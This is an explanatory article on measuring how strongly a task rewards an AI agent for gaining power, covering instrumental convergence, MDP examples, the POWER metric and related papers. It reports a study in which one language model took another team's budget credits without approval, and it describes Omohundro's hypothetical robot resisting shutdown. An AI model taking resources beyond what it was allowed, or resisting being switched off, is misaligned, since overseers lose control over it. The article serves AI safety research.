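# Measuring how strongly a task environment rewards gaining power

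## What does it mean for a task to reward power?

In AI research, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its present position. Money, computing time, access rights, information and freedom from interruption all give an agent power. Roughly, a task rewards power when an agent can do it better by gaining power first, and the larger the improvement, the more strongly the task rewards power. For example, a trading program can earn more if it starts with more capital, but a program that corrects the spelling in one letter does the job no better with administrator rights over the whole office network.

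### The instrumental convergence thesis

Interest in the question comes from a prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so letting people switch it off has very low value by its own standard of success, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal, including chess. Neither behavior requires a built-in wish to survive or be rich.

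*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these goals, and lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, reasoning better, having better technology and having more resources. Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals, but nobody would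 say that people have a drive to file one.

Most of the items on that list are ways of getting or keeping power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. By this definition, money is power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals have become harder to reach. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes power as the ability to influence the probability of various outcomes. In ordinary speech, a person's power is often the ability to get what that person wants. Tarsney sets this sense aside because predicting what an agent will do without knowing its goals requires a notion of power that does not depend on those goals.

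Survival counts as power on this definition. Tarsney borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent could (with some idealisation) do nothing too, so survival never leaves it with fewer possibilities. Free information also counts, because an agent that has learned something can still act as though it had not. Money, energy and computing power help with a great many goals, but Tarsney concedes that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to treat them as helping with every goal.

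Bostrom names several exceptions to the thesis. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge if acquiring it takes time and effort. Developing a technology may take more resources than the technology is worth, particularly to an agent that cares little about the distant future. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may gain too little from pursuing more to justify the effort. In each case, gaining power takes more effort or resources than the benefit justifies, so deciding whether a given task is an exception requires a description of the task precise enough to calculate and compare the two.

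### A robot, a key and three rooms

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a robot might have one parcel to deliver in an office. It starts in a corridor that leads to three rooms. Room A is open, rooms B and C are locked, and a master key hangs on the corridor wall. On its first step, the robot can enter A or pick up the key. With the key, it can enter any of the three rooms on the next step. The task ends when the robot enters a room.

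The states are the situations the robot can be in: in the corridor without the key, in the corridor with the key, and in each of the rooms. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The state must therefore include whatever the robot is holding. This makes power easier to measure, because anything an agent has acquired, such as a key, a password or a bank balance, appears in the model as a difference between two states.

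A transition probability is the chance that taking a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. In the office these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but in other environments they can fall in between. The MIT Press textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* gives the example of a penguin on slippery ice, which moves in the direction it intends half the time and otherwise slides to one of the other neighbouring squares.

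A reward function assigns a number to what happens. If the parcel is for room B, the robot gets a reward of 1 for entering B and 0 for anything else. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. At γ = 0.9, a delivery on the robot's second step is worth 0.9. When γ is near 1, the agent is farsighted because later rewards count almost as much as early ones.

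A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows the policy, and the optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves. One finds it by working backwards. With the parcel for B, a robot in the corridor with the key can enter B at once, so that state has an optimal value of 1. The starting state is one step earlier. From there the robot can enter A for a return of 0, or pick up the key, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The optimal policy picks up the key, and the optimal value at the start is 0.9. (If the lock on B jammed for good one time in ten, the expected return would drop to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.)

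### Power held, power that pays, power taken

People who say that an agent is "under pressure to seek power" may be referring to any of three quantities, each of which has its own value in the office example.

The power that a position gives depends on the environment's rules. A robot with the key can reach three rooms on its next step, and a robot without it can reach one, whatever the address on the parcel. POWER, a measure from Turner and colleagues, puts a number on this kind of power by averaging a position's optimal value over many reward functions. Some pairs of positions have no obvious order, though. A key that opens only B and a key that opens only C would each let the robot do something that the other would not. One might call the two positions equal, since each key adds one room, but Tarsney proves more generally that no notion of power that qualifies as a convergent goal ranks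 all the options an agent might face.

The gain from power depends on both the rules and the task's reward. It is the best expected return on a task minus the best expected return when the agent may not take the power-gaining action, here picking up the key. The key opens the same doors in each of the following cases, but the gain differs. For a parcel addressed to B, the gain is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. For a parcel addressed to A, it is 1 − 1 = 0, because A's door is open and fetching the key would only cause a delay. If either room accepts the parcel, with a reward of 0.6 in A and 1 in B, the best return is 0.9 with the key and 0.6 without it, so the gain is 0.3. If γ then falls to 0.5, fetching the key returns only 0.5, so the robot does better to enter A at once and the gain is 0.

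Decision theorists treat information in much the same way. Bostrom explains that, in formal models, the value of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. This difference is never negative, and it is zero if the information will never affect a decision. The gain from power is also never negative, because an agent that can pick up the key can also leave it on the wall.

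How much power an agent takes depends on the rules, the reward and the agent itself. In *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), two language models worked on the same cloud-computing job, with the approved route blocked and a budget 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The models faced the same environment and task but differed in propensity, which is how often an agent chooses a behaviour, as distinct from whether it can do so or would profit from it.

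An agent can therefore gain power when the task doesn't reward it, or fail to gain power when the task does. The table gives the return (at γ = 0.9) for a robot that takes the key and for one that leaves it, on two deliveries.

| Delivery | Takes the key | Leaves the key |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel for B (gain from power 0.9) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Parcel for A (gain from power 0) | 0.9 | 1 |

A robot that fetches the key before delivering to A gains power it doesn't need and reduces its return by a tenth. Trained agents do make this kind of mistake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. A key that will never open a chest is a simple example of excess power, meaning power beyond what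 the task requires.

In the opposite corner of the table, a robot with a parcel for B leaves the key on the wall and earns nothing. It may not have discovered what the key does, or it may have a rule against touching keys. Thorstad gives the human example that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore splits the instrumental convergence thesis into the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, but Thorstad argues that this step needs its own support. He adds that even a proof that agents pursue power would leave open how much of it they pursue, just as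 most people work for a salary but very few try to rule the world.

The step is safest for an agent whose only aim is the task's reward and who always finds the best policy. Such an agent would take the key when delivering to B and leave it when delivering to A. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies of this kind and left the extension to policies that real systems learn for later work. For a trained agent, how often it takes power is poor evidence of how strongly the task rewards power. A robot with a fixed habit of fetching the key would fetch it on every delivery to either place, and an observer who only counted the fetching would conclude that the two tasks reward power equally.

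### Why a number is wanted

Much of the argument about AI risk depends on how common it is for tasks to reward power. Thorstad reports that one leading case for expecting alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) to be difficult relies on the claim that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. If that is right, almost any job worth giving to a capable agent also gives it a reason to gain more power than it started with. More hopefully, many useful jobs may be like the delivery to room A, and developers may be able to favour such jobs or redesign others to resemble them. Unlocking room B before the robot starts, for example, would reduce the gain from power on a delivery there to zero. But developers need a way to measure this gain before they can check whether a particular useful task puts little pressure on an agent to gain power.

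A yes-or-no test of whether a task rewards power would not be much use, because nearly every task might pass it. Bostrom considers an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if there is no penalty for using resources and no other action has a higher expected value, the agent has a reason to continue indefinitely. Turner and colleagues cite a more extreme thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, in which an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might rationally turn the whole planet into computing resources. Both tasks would pass the test, but they may differ in how much an additional unit of resources improves the agent's prospects. A small penalty for using resources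 might be enough to stop the paperclip maker but make no difference to the prover.

We can work out the gain for the office robot in a minute because its environment has only five states and a handful of actions. An agent with a web browser and a company's cloud account works in an environment whose states nobody has listed, and often nobody has written down the reward function either.

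## How much does power help with one given task?

The gain from power on a task is V − V₀, where V is the best expected return and V₀ is the best expected return without power-gaining actions. Both values assume perfect play, so the gain depends on the task and not on any particular agent.

Reward units are arbitrary. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, the gain grows a hundredfold although the task hasn't changed. Dividing the gain by the best return removes this effect. The result, (V − V₀)/V, is the share of the best return that an agent would lose if it could not gain power. For the office robot with a parcel for room B, the share is 100%, because without the key the robot delivers nothing. The share still requires a sensible zero point for returns, because a fixed bonus for starting work raises V and V₀ equally, which shrinks the share without changing the gain.

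### An upgrade that takes ten steps

In a made-up example, an agent has H steps and gets a reward of 1 for each item it makes, with no discounting. It can make one item per step, or it can spend the first 10 steps on an upgrade, making nothing, and then make two items per step. It makes H items without the upgrade and 2(H − 10) with it, so the upgrade increases the total reward only if H exceeds 20.

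With 12 steps, an agent that takes the upgrade has two steps left for production and makes 4 items instead of 12. The best policy skips the upgrade, so barring it doesn't lower the best return, and the gain is zero (not −8). With 100 steps, the agent makes 180 items with the upgrade and 100 without it, so the gain is 80 items, or 44% of the best return.

Now suppose that only the first 15 items count. An agent with 100 steps earns 15 with or without the upgrade, so the gain is zero. The agent finishes at step 15 without the upgrade and during step 18 with it, because seven and a half steps of work remain after step 10. The upgrade is therefore a mistake if finishing early has any value.

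| Steps available | Items that count | Return without upgrade | Return with upgrade | Gain from power | Share of best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | all | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | all | 100 | 180 | 80 | 44% |
| 1,000 | all | 1,000 | 1,980 | 980 | 49% |
| 100 | first 120 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 100 | first 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

As the horizon grows, the number of extra items grows without limit, but the gain always stays below 50% of the output with the upgrade, because the upgrade can at most double output. A cap on useful output removes the gain entirely only if the agent can reach the cap without the upgrade in the time available. The longer the upgrade takes to acquire, the more steps an agent needs to benefit from it. If it took 5 steps, even the agent with 12 steps would gain 2 items, and if it took 50, the agent with 100 steps would gain nothing.

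Discounting works much like a short horizon. With no deadline and a discount rate of γ, the upgrade is worthwhile only if 2γ¹⁰ > 1, so γ must be above about 0.933. This threshold quantifies one of Bostrom's exceptions, the agent that cares too little about the distant future to develop a technology.

### How much power is worth buying

Agents can often gain power more than once. Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, analysed an online game in which players earn cookies and spend them on items that produce more cookies. They proved that if a player wants to reach M cookies as quickly as possible and currently produces cookies at rate G, an item with price y that adds x to that rate is worth buying if and only if M/y ≥ 1 + G/x. With a rate of 1 and an item that costs 10 and adds 1, the rule gives M ≥ 20, the same break-even point as in the upgrade example. They also proved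 that the best plan has a buying phase followed by a waiting phase, since an item produces more the earlier the player buys it. An observer who watched only the buying phase would see the player do nothing but acquire productive capacity, even though the player's only goal is a fixed number of cookies.

Their formulas also show how much power a task rewards. Suppose the target is 100 cookies and an item always costs 10 cookies and adds 1 cookie per second. The player needs 100 seconds with no purchases, 60 with one, 48 with two and 38.3 with eight. The eighth purchase saves about a seventh of a second, the ninth saves nothing and a tenth would slow the player down.

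If prices stayed fixed, the number of worthwhile purchases would grow roughly in proportion to the target. In the real game, each purchase raises the item's price by 15%, so the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the target, and a target ten times as large justifies only about 16 more purchases. How much a bigger task increases the reward for power therefore depends heavily on how quickly power gets more expensive.

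### Models of resource acquisition

*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) defines the value of a bundle of resources as the expected return of the best policy that an agent can carry out with it. The gain from switching bundles is the difference between their values. In the paper's example, a delivery firm needs a truck to make any delivery, a forklift to deliver appliances, and a mechanic to repair a broken truck. It can afford only two of the three. If the truck starts in good condition, the best plan is to deliver appliances and service the truck before it can break, so a mechanic adds nothing. If the truck starts out broken, the best plan the firm can afford uses a mechanic instead of a forklift. The gain from a resource therefore depends on the starting state. It also depends on what else the firm has, since a forklift is useless without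 a truck.

Dolgov and Durfee prove that however one values bundles of indivisible resources, as long as having more is never worse, some MDP produces exactly those values. So there is no general formula for converting an amount of resources into a gain, and one has to solve the task to find the gain.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a toy model to make Omohundro's argument precise. The model's universe consists of regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and the resources in a region determine which actions are possible there. Actions can consume, preserve or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions.

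Their main theorem concerns a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Let u be the highest total utility the agent can reach elsewhere without resources from this region. Suppose the agent could harvest the region with a plan that replaces whatever resources it uses, and the harvest would allow a total above u. Then every optimal strategy takes a resource-producing action in the region, because a strategy that leaves the region unharvested can reach at most u. This condition on the total means that the gain from power is positive. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δ, the conclusion still holds when the harvest allows a total elsewhere above u + Δ, which means the gain exceeds the most the agent could lose by spoiling the region.

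Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an illustration called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it permanently, to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Its utility is a weighted count of the 1s. Suppose that the agent places no value on region h, which has ten bits, and that the only other region has ten 0s, each worth 1 if flipped. If the agent may not touch h, it has to burn five of the 0s to flip the other five, for a total of 5. If it can burn all ten bits in h, it can flip all ten 0s. Access to h therefore adds 5, half of the best return of 10. With only two 0s to flip, the agent would need only two bits from h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will burn all of h, or all but one bit, as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, so that it does not run out of uses for energy.

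An agent may still seek power when its gain from doing so is zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that if the agent can harvest a region it doesn't care about without disrupting an optimal plan, then at least one optimal strategy harvests it, even if the resources are useless. Similarly, the agent that needs only 15 items and has 100 steps has no reason to prefer either option, since it earns 15 with or without the upgrade. A small penalty for upgrading, or a small bonus for speed, would break the tie.

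The model has no deadline, no discounting and no penalty for longer plans, so it can't represent the agent in the upgrade example that has only 12 steps. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent finds the best strategy however hard the search, and that it stands outside its environment, which makes survival awkward to model. They still find it implausible that a powerful AI system with no preferences about humans would leave the Earth's resources alone, and they note that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. That figure measures what an agent could acquire, but the gain depends on how much another joule would help with the task. For an agent with 15 items to make, it may not help at all.

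### The price of one more unit

For resources that come in small units, such as money, computing time and text, a developer may want to know how much one more unit would help the agent. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a limit, or budget, on the expected use of some resource. The usual way to solve one is to subtract a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, from the agent's reward for each unit it uses, and to adjust λ until the agent's use fits the budget. Under standard mathematical conditions, the final λ equals the rate at which the best return rises as the budget grows, or λ = ∂J*/∂β, where J* is the best return and β is the budget.

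*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to three cooperating agents that answer questions from a large database of linked facts. The agents have separate budgets for edits to their working set of facts, for interaction steps, and for tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). During training, the price of a resource rises when average use exceeds the budget and falls, but never below zero, when average use is under the budget. The optimal price of a step equals the improvement in the rate of exactly correct answers that one more step would bring. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses the same kind of price to divide a budget among the phases of a job done by language models. The last unit of money adds the same amount in every phase that receives any, except in phases that have reached their maximum.

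The shadow price of a resource is zero when the agent already has more than it can use. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) describes this case for marketing budgets. If even the most expensive policy is within the budget, the limit has no effect and the multiplier is zero.

A task can reward power strongly even when the price is low. In the cookie game with a target of 100, the eighth purchase saves a seventh of a second, but a ban on all purchases would delay the player by almost 62 seconds. The price measures only the value of the last unit, whereas the gain from power includes everything that the ban removes. Prices for different resources also have different units, so comparing a price per token with a price per step requires knowing how many tokens a step is worth.

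Prices work best for resources that an agent can acquire a little at a time. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best return is concave in the level of the constraints, so each further unit of a budget adds no more than the one before. The proof requires at least one policy that meets every constraint with room to spare. The constraints apply to averages, so an agent can follow a plan that uses a lot of the resource in some episodes and one that uses little in others. A robot making a single delivery can't do this with a master key, because it can't acquire part of a key. It is better to compare the two optimal values directly for keys, passwords and administrator rights.

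### Incentives in causal diagrams

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) examine only whether an incentive can exist, which requires no numbers. They draw a diagram with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other variables, and arrows for causal influence. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its decision affects its utility through that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

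One example is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate the opinions. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not affect the reward, so the incentive would disappear.

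The same test applies to power if the middle variable is something like money or access. In the upgrade example, the chain runs from the decision through the production rate to the number of items that count. The gain is 0 for 12 steps, 80 for 100 steps and 0 for a cap of 15, but the chain is the same in all three cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives.

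Putting numbers into their definition separates some of these cases, but it still doesn't measure the gain. Under the definition, the production rate is changed to the value it would have under a different decision, while everything else stays the same. With 12 steps, the agent would then have the doubled rate for all 12 steps and make 24 items instead of 12. The definition leaves out the ten steps that the upgrade takes, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the rate even though its best policy is to skip the upgrade. With 100 steps and a cap of 15, the doubled rate would make no difference, so there is no incentive.

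A second concept in the paper, the value of control, is closer to the gain from power. It compares the best utility the agent can get with the best it could get if it could also set some variable itself. Everitt and colleagues only ask whether the difference is positive, not how large it is. They also apply the concept to variables the agent cannot affect, such as the opinions a user held before seeing any posts.

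### Paying for power itself

So far, power has been only a means to a reward. People may also want power for itself, and economists have used willingness to pay, the most that someone would give up to get something, to tell the two motives apart. In the upgrade example, an agent with 100 steps would benefit from the upgrade if it took fewer than 50 steps to get, and an agent with 12 steps would benefit if it took fewer than 6. An agent that cared only about items would have no reason to use more steps than that, so doing so would suggest that the agent had made a mistake or valued upgrades in themselves.

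*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) describes an experiment in which power has no instrumental value. Each participant first made repeated choices between two ways of dividing points between two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second stranger an amount that changed from round to round, until the researchers had found two divisions that the participant considered equally good. Participants then stated, through a series of choices, how much they would pay to pick one of these two divisions themselves rather than let someone else pick. Since they had no preference between the divisions and their own earnings didn't depend on which one was picked, any payment was for the power to choose.

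Gomez-Martinez and Herz found such a pair of divisions for 1,514 of their 1,800 participants, who came from six countries. Of these, 41.4% would pay to make the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who wanted the choice gave up 8.2% of their endowment on average.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing two sets of choices. In the first, a player could accept $12.30 each for herself and a partner, or give up a small sum for the right to set the partner's payment anywhere between $0 and $16.30. In the second, she could give up the same sum to get the payments she had chosen before, as a fixed package. A player who paid only in the first case wanted to make the decision and cared little about the resulting payments. About 28% of players fitted this pattern, and they gave up more than 10% of their potential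 earnings. Almost nobody did so when the partner was a charity, or when paying only meant that a computer chose the partner's payment at random.

Both experiments define power more narrowly than the AI literature does, as influence over what other people receive, but their design still applies. When power brings no gain, any amount people pay for it reflects how much they value power itself. When it does bring a gain, their payments may also reflect a desire for that gain.

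### Which actions count?

The main weakness of the gain from power is that someone has to decide which actions to bar, and the size of the gain can depend heavily on that decision. Suppose the office robot with a parcel for room B can also ask a colleague to unlock the door, which takes one step longer than fetching the key. Its return is 0.9 with the key and 0.81 with the colleague's help. If only picking up the key counts as gaining power, the gain is 0.09. If asking for help counts too, because it also opens a room the robot could not otherwise enter, the gain is 0.9.

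A formal definition still requires judgement. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an action counts as resource-producing if it yields any resource that the agent did not put into it. The modeller has to list the resources, and the definition covers ordinary exchanges. A robot that swaps ten coins for a stamp has produced a new resource, so barring all such actions would stop it from posting a letter. It is even harder to judge what counts as gaining power for a trading program, because its profit is both the reward for the task and the capital for further trades. If every action that increases its capital counts, then all of its profit is a gain from power by definition.

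Barring more actions can never raise V₀, so a longer list of barred actions never produces a smaller gain. A researcher could calculate the gain for the shortest and longest defensible lists and report both results. No definition is likely to settle every doubtful case, given Tarsney's proof about options that power cannot rank. But instead of drawing up the list by hand, a researcher could calculate from the environment's rules which actions improve an agent's prospects on average over many different goals.

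## How is power computed from an environment's rules?

POWER, a measure introduced by Turner and colleagues, scores a position by how well an agent starting there could do on average over many goals. Calculating it requires the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities, but not a particular task. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explains the idea by asking what you would do if you knew you would one day have a goal, but not which one. You would save money, make friends and learn things that seem likely to matter, because these would help whether you ended up wanting to be a janitor or the President of the United States.

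### The definition

A goal here is a reward function R that depends only on the state. The researcher chooses a distribution over reward functions, meaning a rule for drawing them at random. The POWER of a state s at discount rate γ is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under the reward function R, and E stands for the average over the distribution.

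The agent gets a separate best policy for each reward function, as if it found out its goal before acting. If it instead had to follow a single policy for all goals, and the distribution treated all states alike, every policy would earn the same on average and no position would be better than any other.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state. The agent collects that reward whatever it does, so the reward reflects luck rather than control. When the distribution treats all states alike, the subtraction lowers every state's power by the same average amount and doesn't change their ranking.

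The remaining rewards add up to γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + ⋯, where r₁ is the reward on the next step. Dividing by γ gives r₁ a weight of 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ then turns the sum into a weighted average, because the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. POWER is therefore an amount of reward per step. For example, a state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever scores 0.5 whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99. Without the factor of 1 − γ, it would score 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99.

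POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward available anywhere in the environment. An agent attains this maximum if it can reach any state in one step and stay there.

Suppose that each state in the office robot example has an independent reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the robot stays in the first room it enters and collects the reward there at every step. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). With the master key, the robot can choose the best of three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4. With a key that opens only B or only C, it can choose between that room and A, so its POWER is 2/3. With no key in its hand or on the wall, it has to enter A, so its POWER is 1/2.

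Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. Picking up the master key leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and entering room A leads to one with a POWER of 1/2, so picking up the key seeks more POWER. This is true even for a robot that has a parcel for room A and so gains nothing from the key.

An agent usually gives up POWER when it achieves its goal. At γ = 0.9, the robot has a POWER of about 0.74 beside the key, 0.75 holding the key and 0.5 once in a room. In reply to a reader's comment, Harris suggests that a very capable agent would do the same on a larger scale, first accumulating POWER that would serve many goals and then using it up to pursue its own. He proposes testing this by plotting an agent's POWER at each state it visits.

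### Three positions compared

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with three states from a small environment, again with independent rewards between 0 and 1.

The first is a dead end that the agent can never leave. The agent receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the POWER is 1/2.

In the second, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It picks the state with the higher reward and collects that reward from the next step onwards, so the POWER is 2/3.

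In the third, the agent can also stay or move to a neighbour, but from the neighbour it must return on the next step. Its best policy is to stay if its present state has the higher reward, and to alternate between the two states if the neighbour does. Either way, it gets the higher of the two rewards on odd steps, which averages 2/3, and the reward of its present state on even steps, which averages 1/2. The odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the even steps γ/(1 + γ), so the POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

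| Position | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Neighbour it must return from | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Two places to stay | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer either of the last two positions, since each offers a choice of two rewards. A farsighted agent does better in the one that gives it two places to stay.

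In the middle row, POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as the agent becomes more farsighted. The optimal value rises, but the factor 1 − γ shrinks. This contradicts Harris's remark in a footnote that POWER always rises with farsightedness because the optimal value does. The remark is true of Harris's own environments, where the agent can stay in any cell, so an optimal agent's prospects never get worse along its route. Giving more weight to later steps therefore can't lower the average.

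### Estimating POWER by sampling

Few environments are simple enough for a formula like this, so Harris estimated POWER by sampling reward functions and solving the environment for each one.

1. Draw a reward function by giving every state an independent random number between 0 and 1.
2. Find the optimal value of every state by value iteration. Start with a value of 0 everywhere. Replace each state's value with its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state under the best available action. Repeat until the values stop changing.
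3. For each state, subtract its reward from its value and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ.
4. Repeat with many more reward functions and average the results for each state.

One example is the agent whose neighbour sends it straight back, with γ = 0.9. If the first draw gives its present state a reward of 0.2 and the neighbour 0.8, the agent alternates between them, and step 3 gives (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2)/1.9 = 0.516. If the second draw gives 0.7 and 0.4, the agent stays where it is and the result is 0.7. The average after two draws is 0.608, which is close to the exact value of 0.588, though partly by luck.

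Power takes longer to compute for more farsighted agents, because each pass of value iteration multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Cutting that error to a thousandth takes 3 passes at γ = 0.1, 66 at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. Sampling more reward functions makes the estimate more accurate. For the dead end, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03 after 100 draws and 0.003 after 10,000. Comparisons between states are often more accurate than this, because one run of value iteration covers every state under the same reward function, and unusually high rewards tend to raise all the estimates together.

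Turner and colleagues published code that computes POWER exactly for small environments without chance events, when rewards are drawn uniformly at random. In October 2022, Gladstone AI released POWERplay, a set of Python tools that estimates POWER in single-agent settings and some two-agent settings. The tools can reproduce any figure from the company's experiments. Gladstone AI hoped that a bright graduate student could start reproducing them within an hour.

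### Grids and mazes

Harris began with a three-by-three grid on which the agent can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. The centre had the most POWER and the corners the least. Every cell is within two steps of the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart. An agent that looks only one step ahead can choose from three cells in a corner, four on an edge and five in the centre, so its POWER is 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively.

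The next environment was a small maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER depended almost entirely on the number of exits. It was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and all junctions scored about the same wherever they were. (The formula for the best of n rewards gives about 0.80 for a junction with three exits, 0.75 for a corridor and 0.67 for a dead end.) As Harris raised γ in stages to 0.99, the high scores shifted from the outlying junctions to a few cells near the middle, from which the whole maze is within seven steps. The same thing happened on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

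Harris takes this as a hint that farsighted agents might compete, since they would all value the same few positions. But he rescaled the colours on his heat maps for each value of γ, so they show only relative POWER. The absolute differences between cells shrink as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, and rewards range from 0 to 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, no cell in the maze can therefore have over 0.07 less POWER than a central cell seven steps away. For the short-sighted agent, a dead end has about 0.13 less POWER than a junction. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell approaches 31/32, because an agent with unlimited time can walk to the best cell from anywhere.

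Starting one step further away loses the agent at most about one step's reward, which is very little in a long future. So for a farsighted agent, large differences in POWER come from moves that it can't quickly undo. The office robot loses a third of its POWER by entering a room because it can't come out again. If it could leave and still fetch the key, the loss would almost vanish as γ approached 1. Such a measure will strongly register a destroyed backup or a permanent shutdown, but barely register borrowed access that the agent could obtain again in a minute.

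### What the agent can really find

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that this can produce odd results. For example, under some policy you would choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

Their more precise example is an environment with a vast number of actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. From the left, half lead to final state 1 and half to final state 2. From the right, one action leads to final state 3, one leads to final state 4, and all the others lead to final state 5. An agent that learns by trying actions will soon reach final states 1, 2 and 5, but it won't find the single actions that lead to 3 and 4 over any reasonable period. In practice, it can choose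 among only three of the five final states.

To handle this, Turner and colleagues define a suboptimal version of POWER. They replace the best policy for each reward function with the policy that the agent would actually come up with, roughly the best one it knows about, and average the results as before. With uniform random rewards and γ close to 1, the example gives these values:

| What the agent knows | Start | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
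|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two hidden actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows everything has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three outcomes, while an agent that hasn't found the hidden actions has more on the left. The same move can therefore increase one agent's POWER and reduce another's. An agent can also gain POWER without moving, by learning more about its environment.

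Suboptimal POWER suits real agents better, but it depends on the agent as well as the environment's rules. To estimate it, researchers give the agent many goals and record how well it does on each, and the result applies only to that agent. In a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal play and study decision-makers that range from optimal to random.

### A human and an AI in one maze

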